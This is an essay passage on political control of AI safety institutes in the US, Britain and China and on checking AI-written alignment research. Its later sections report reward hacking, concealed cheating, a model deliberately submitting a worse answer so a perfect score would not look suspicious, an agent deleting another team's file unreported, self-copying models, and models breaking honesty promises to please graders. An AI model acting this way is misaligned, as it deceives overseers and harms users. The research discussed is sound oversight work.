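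### New names and missions

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would gain a team to study criminal uses of AI. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

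The AI Now Institute saw the change as a turn towards defence and national security. That was a fair reading, since the AI Security Institute was to work with the defence ministry's laboratory, but the AI Security Institute did not abandon alignment. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It gave less priority to bias, which Kyle said other parts of his department would deal with.

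The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its assistant, Claude, in public services. The British government therefore hopes to benefit from Anthropic while the government's own institute tests the company's models.

The American changes went further. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, EMEA Tribune's copy of a WIRED report, describes a new agreement for outside scientists who worked with the US institute. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

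Smith (2025), a critic of the change, points out that the previous agreement encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in models' answers, and that the new wording echoes an executive order President Trump signed in January. The priority therefore seems to have come from the White House rather than researchers. By asking researchers to reduce ideological bias, NIST assumed that the bias exists, although it did not tell anyone what to find.

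In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of an advocacy group as a continuation of the institute's core mission. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center's mission still includes testing American models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but also includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

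CAISI's focus on demonstrable risks favours dangers that testers can already reproduce, whereas much alignment research concerns failures that may appear only in more capable systems. The Commerce Department also assigned CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems without mentioning American ones, although a model that hides what it is doing is dangerous whichever country it comes from.

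### American control over models and findings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would review the most capable models before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable.

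The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice everyone lost access. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. Meanwhile OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration approved a wider release in July.

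The legal basis for all this was weak. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without authority from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export law a strained fit for the action against Anthropic. It also noted that in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

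The motive is also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon had apparently told the government about a way around the model's safeguards, but the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The Center for American Progress is also very critical but concedes the action may have been legitimate.

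Whatever the motive, the episode gave developers a reason to disclose less. Anthropic disclosed that its model had a dangerous ability and then lost the right to sell the model for over two weeks. Another company with a similar finding might now delay publishing it or describe it more mildly.

The government finished the voluntary framework by August but has not published it. Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. He says the public still does not know basic facts about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain's institute could lose pre-release access to new American models, even though it has about eight times CAISI's budget.

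Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents despite an agreement reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the administration withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of security tests can help attackers. But without seeing the rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies them equally to companies it likes and dislikes.

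In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found much easier to misuse than American ones. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring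 the centre more money and influence. There is no public evidence that any finding has been altered, but outsiders cannot check for changes in research that is not published.

### China's rules and China's researchers

Under rules in force since August 2023, China requires companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion to pass an official security assessment and register their algorithms. The chatbots' output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state.

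A technical standard from February 2024 turns these demands into tests. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

These Chinese rules control content far more than American ones do. Trump's order against "woke AI" applies only to models that federal agencies buy. But the Chinese rules are public, whereas the American framework is secret.

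The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public and exempt models that researchers use internally. Chinese scientists publish alarming results about Chinese models. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that, when given suitable tools and told to copy itself, a model from Alibaba succeeded in 90% of trials and one from the American company Meta in 50%. Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University found that language models tend to slip back towards their original behaviour when trained further, which suggests that alignment training may be shallow. Their paper won an award at a leading international conference in 2025.

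Neither result concerns politics. A researcher in China would risk much more by studying how censorship makes models less truthful about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese alignment research may therefore be good evidence about self-copying but much poorer evidence about honesty. In the United States, NIST's partners may likewise have avoided studying racial bias after March 2025. An American academic could still study it without NIST's help, though perhaps with less money.

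### Punishment

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets research priorities | Yes: security, competitiveness and "ideological bias" | Yes: security, crime and alignment | Yes, through state laboratories and grants |
| Controls release of models | Yes, under unpublished rules | No general system | Yes, under published rules |
| Has punished an alignment researcher for a finding | No known case | No known case | No known case |

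The closest American case is Collin Burns, who became head of CAISI in April 2026 and lost the job within days. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the Washington Post reported that the administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. If so, the administration punished him for his association with a company rather than for a scientific conclusion. That is still harmful, because many of the people best qualified to test advanced models have worked for an AI developer.

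The Chinese and US governments have both punished experts in fields other than AI. In January 2020 Chinese officials closed Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory for "rectification" the day after his team published the genome of the new coronavirus. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it released poor employment figures, which he claimed were rigged. Both cases involved unwelcome information, so alignment research may not be safe from similar treatment.

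### The argument from rivalry

Governments and companies often defend rapid AI development by arguing that a rival will otherwise develop the technology first. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, as Fortune (2025) reports.

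The argument has some merit, because if a less careful country will build a dangerous technology anyway, one country's restraint may change only who controls it. Trusting rivals has also gone badly before. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and secretly expanded its own programme.

Whether racing is safer depends on how much worse it would be for the rival to win. Suppose a country that races has a 90% chance of finishing first and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it does. If it slows down, its chance of finishing first falls to 50%, but its own risk falls to 5%. These are the total risks of disaster:

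| Risk of disaster if the rival finishes first | If the country races | If it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 12.5% |

Racing is safer in the first row and more dangerous in the second. People in a democracy can reasonably think that a dictatorship would put powerful AI to much worse use than their own government would. But if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, who builds it matters less, and the second row is closer to the truth.

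Alignment research therefore threatens the case for racing more directly than most research does. Evidence that rushed systems are hard to control, whoever builds them, is a reason to slow down. Officials already committed to winning have a motive to doubt this evidence, refuse to fund the research, or treat the researchers as helping the other side. Soviet officials similarly accused geneticists with foreign allies of disloyalty.

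People can also cite rivalry to justify opposite policies. The American government restricted Mythos partly to keep it from foreigners, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. Anyone who argues from rivalry should say what evidence about the rival would change their mind. Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not build one, Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

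### International research statements

Scientists from rival countries still work together on AI safety. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants, including researchers from American developers and Chinese universities. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also points out that rivals have good reason to share some of this research, since none of them benefits from an accident.

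The organisers drafted the text, collected comments and kept the points that had broad support. This is a sensible way to list research topics, but it leaves readers with little idea of who disagreed about what. Agreeing that a topic deserves study is also much easier than accepting an unwelcome result.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, handles disagreement better than American geneticists did in 1956, when they hid their disputes about radiation. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China. The writers had the final say over the content and made no policy recommendations. They wrote that some experts find loss of human control over AI implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it unlikely but serious enough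 to deserve attention.

Governments do not have to act on the report, and the United States declined to back the second edition in 2026, according to Bengio. That edition was still published, and the first had some influence in Britain, where Kyle cited it as his reason for keeping risks from the models themselves on the institute's agenda.

### How far this resembles 1948

None of these countries has done to alignment research what the Soviet Union did to genetics in August 1948. American and British researchers can criticise their governments in public, and those who lose official support can move to a university, a company or another country. Chinese researchers have less freedom, but the state has not imposed a theory of alignment on them. The current situation most clearly resembles an earlier stage of the Lysenko affair, when Soviet officials decided which farm results to make public.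 The American government now has similar control over CAISI's test results, although independent researchers can still publish their own.

A government may legitimately prefer research on cyberattacks to research on bias. The following would be evidence that it was dictating results:

- Officials changed a report's conclusions without giving a scientific reason.
- An agency published its rivals' failures and withheld similar failures by domestic companies.
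- Researchers repeatedly lost jobs, grants or visas soon after publishing unwelcome findings.
- Scientists gave different answers in anonymous surveys, or after leaving the country, from those they had given in public.

Congress could check the first two by demanding CAISI's unpublished reports and earlier drafts. Members began asking in August 2026 why the reports had stopped. In June, a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect the findings only if it also required the centre to publish them.

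## Who can check alignment research written by developers' own AI systems?

AI models now write much of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of their research, including alignment research. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a route to solving the alignment problem that relies heavily on automated alignment research. A developer's model would then help assess whether people can trust its successors.

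Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot distinguish a correct paper from a convincing but incorrect one, training rewards both equally. According to *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026), some research agents already aim for conference acceptance as a stand-in for scientific value.

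Human reviewers do not reliably catch even simple faults. Thais and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Those papers were only about 1% of the total accepted, but looking up a reference is far easier than checking an experiment.

### Why proofs are easier to check

When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules. The checker rejects a wrong proof no matter how convincing it looks. People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they wanted to prove, but the theorem is usually much shorter than its proof.

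Some alignment results are almost as easy to check. If a developer reports that a new method halved a model's rate of cheating on a published test, anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. But researchers mostly want to know whether the method will work on a more capable model that nobody has built yet, perhaps in a situation where that model could successfully escape human control. Carlsmith calls such situations "dangerous inputs", and nobody can safely create one to test the method. Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn about later models from today's, so two of them can accept the same experiment and draw opposite conclusions. A persuasive but unreliable AI author could most easily mislead people about what an experiment implies for future models.

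An AI agent can also mislead without inventing anything. Suppose it runs 20 independent analyses on data that contain no real effect, and reports any result that had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. It has a 64% chance of finding at least one such result. An agent can run hundreds of analyses overnight, so a reviewer needs the record of all of them as well as the paper.

### How training can teach a model to please its grader

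Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to measure "reward-seeking", a model's tendency to follow its grader rather than the people it is supposed to serve (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). Ordinary tests rarely reveal this tendency, because whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends.

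The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They took unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, a grader prefers one thing, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

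The researchers could have put these preferences in the model's instructions, but models sometimes recognise such instructions as a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

Most of the experiments concerned harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The models' choices changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

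In a more serious experiment, the model had explicitly promised to be honest but had to break the promise to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high in the first condition as in the second for the late version, but only about twice as high for the early version.

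Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains one such pressure with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads if it is correlated with reproductive success, even if it does not cause that success. In training, reward takes the place of offspring. In the paper's simplest experiment, a trait that earned no reward itself still became more common because it tended to occur in actions that did.

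Even a small advantage compounds over rounds of training. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round multiplies the odds that the model thinks about its grader by 1.2, the ratio of the success rates, the share of attempts in which it does so rises to 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. If the model never thought about the grader at the start, the share would stay at zero.

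*Physics of RL* also hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because guessing what the grader wants helps on almost every task, while a trick suited to one task is useless on most others. In its toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. Real training is much messier, but if the hypothesis is right, simply adding more kinds of tasks would not prevent reward-seeking.

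### How often models cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of them measures reward hacking, or cheating for a high score. Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models, and these are some of their average cheating rates over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
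|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

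The low rates at the top suggest that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan looks for. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a research project with 200 independent runs would have an 80% chance of including at least one in which the agent cheated. A reward-seeking model could also do well on such a test because it recognises that the grader penalises cheating, as Højmark and colleagues warn about alignment tests in general.

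The single percentage also combines different faults. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. That is harmful but different from tampering with a scorer, and a reviewer of AI-written research would want to know the rate of each.

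Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Models can also disguise their actions. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reviewers therefore cannot treat modest, slightly flawed results as a sign of honest work.

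Teams of agents may be worse than single agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A developer that uses agents to review one another's research should therefore remove rejected work from the shared record and not count ten agreeing agents on one team as ten separate opinions.

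### Three questions from the critics of eugenics

Morgan, Heron and Jennings could not examine anyone's genes, yet they found serious errors in eugenic research decades before the Scottish surveys. Their criticisms suggest three questions:

- **How do the researchers define the trait?** Morgan asked this about "feeblemindedness".
- **Could the data have come out otherwise?** Heron showed that ERO field workers searched hardest for the relatives their theory required.
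- **Which other explanations have the researchers excluded?** Jennings pointed out that the same genes can produce different results in different conditions.

A reviewer can ask these questions about an AI system that hasn't been built yet, or about a paper, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The claim that reinforcement learning made o3 more reward-seeking is a useful example.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, which is more careful than Davenport was in his work on "feeblemindedness". But their definition deliberately covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect a different goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The two kinds would look alike under supervision but might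 behave very differently without it. Morgan's worry about using one label for several conditions therefore applies, and a treatment that worked on one kind of model might fail on the other.

The data could easily have shown the late version of o3 following users or OpenAI's leadership, or having no preference. The researchers also tested their method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and in the main check it identified the right authority each time. They had dropped an earlier version of the method, which described only one authority's preference, after it failed a similar check. The ERO, by contrast, never tested its field workers on families whose heredity it already knew.

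The researchers ruled out several other explanations. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, so the documents gave users the opposite preference. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behave, so they gave the model no behavior to imitate. Later versions of o3 might learn from documents better, but then the results for conflicts between other authorities should also have changed more.

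They concede that some unnoticed difference between the documents might favour the grader. A model might also treat a grader's preference as evidence of what good code is, since graders usually reward code that works. That could explain some of the choices about quotation marks, but it hardly explains why the late version broke its promises.

The study therefore strongly supports the narrow claim that o3 came to depend more on what it had learned about its grader during this training run. It gives weaker support to the researchers' forecast that reward-seeking will increase in future models. An AI-written summary could easily confuse the two, and a reviewer who had asked the three questions would notice.

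### Why good questions may not be enough

Heron's criticisms were largely correct but did not stop the Eugenics Record Office. A developer could ignore an equally good critic of its alignment research. Clear questions are harder to ignore when somebody with authority requires an answer, such as an auditor who can delay a model's release or a journal that can refuse a paper.

Reviewers may also share the assumptions they should be questioning. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls a colleague at OpenAI arguing that WebGPT, a project to let language models browse the internet, counted as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, and Ngo understands that much of its code went into ChatGPT. The argument was not absurd, but a definition of alignment that includes web browsing excludes very little.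 People who wanted the project to go ahead had little reason to point this out. Reviewers who hope to work for the developer have another reason not to raise such objections.

Even independent reviewers may lack the right concepts. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that researchers probably describe language models in poor terms, and that this holds back alignment science. He suggests describing the computations that influence a model's actions in particular contexts. Morgan was in a similar position in 1925. He could see that "feeblemindedness" was a bad category, but nobody had a good list of the conditions it covered until Penrose and others had studied patients for years.

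Conceptual criticism can also be wrong. Lysenko rejected the idea of a separate hereditary substance when most geneticists could not yet say confidently what genes were made of. Gene theory still predicted the results of crosses correctly and Lysenko's alternative did not, although his objection sounded like a fair one to a vague concept. Critics of a definition should therefore say what result would show that a different one is better.

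### Predictions, replication and rival models

Advance predictions are harder to dispute than criticisms of a definition, as the Scottish surveys showed. Predictions about AI can also be tested sooner than those about eugenics, because developers release new models every few months, while eugenic predictions took a generation to test. The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* could be tested this way. A developer could publish how much more reward-seeking it expects from a model trained on many kinds of task than from one trained on few, then train both with the same computing power. Vaid registered all 17 experiments in advance. But predictions do not help with the most dangerous case, a model that behaves well until it can safely stop doing so, because by the time the prediction fails it may be too late to act.

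Replication by a rival tests whether a result depends on one team's methods or one company's model. Some evidence of this kind already exists for reward-seeking, and it is mixed. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Fable 5 model and found that unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and used a different method, so its result is valuable support. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the approach used on o3 to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

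One course project on a different model does not refute the o3 result. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the replication may have missed something. But vigji published the code, the documents and every test output, so anyone can investigate why the results differ. Outsiders cannot investigate o3 this way unless OpenAI gives them its unfinished versions. Stubbe could test Lysenko's claims because anyone with a greenhouse can graft tomatoes. Alignment researchers need developers to release more of their materials, or at least to share them with rivals and public institutes.

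Review by other developers' models is the cheapest of these checks and probably the weakest. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the serious errors in a set of papers. If they miss errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if the second misses half of the errors the first missed, 10% do. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors. Developers could measure this overlap by planting errors in papers and counting how many each model finds and how many all of them miss.

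*Foundation Models for Oversight*, by Steinhardt (2026) of the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, proposes building a separate AI system for this work. The system would learn first from a large collection of experiments on one model, then from reinforcement learning on questions with verified answers. A researcher could ask whether the model has an objective it would not disclose, and the system would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data to answer it. Morgan wanted eugenicists to turn vague questions into testable ones too. But reinforcement learning could also train this system to give answers that its grader rewards rather than correct ones, and verified answers are scarcest for questions about hidden objectives. Researchers could supply some by training models to have known hidden objectives and checking whether the system finds them.
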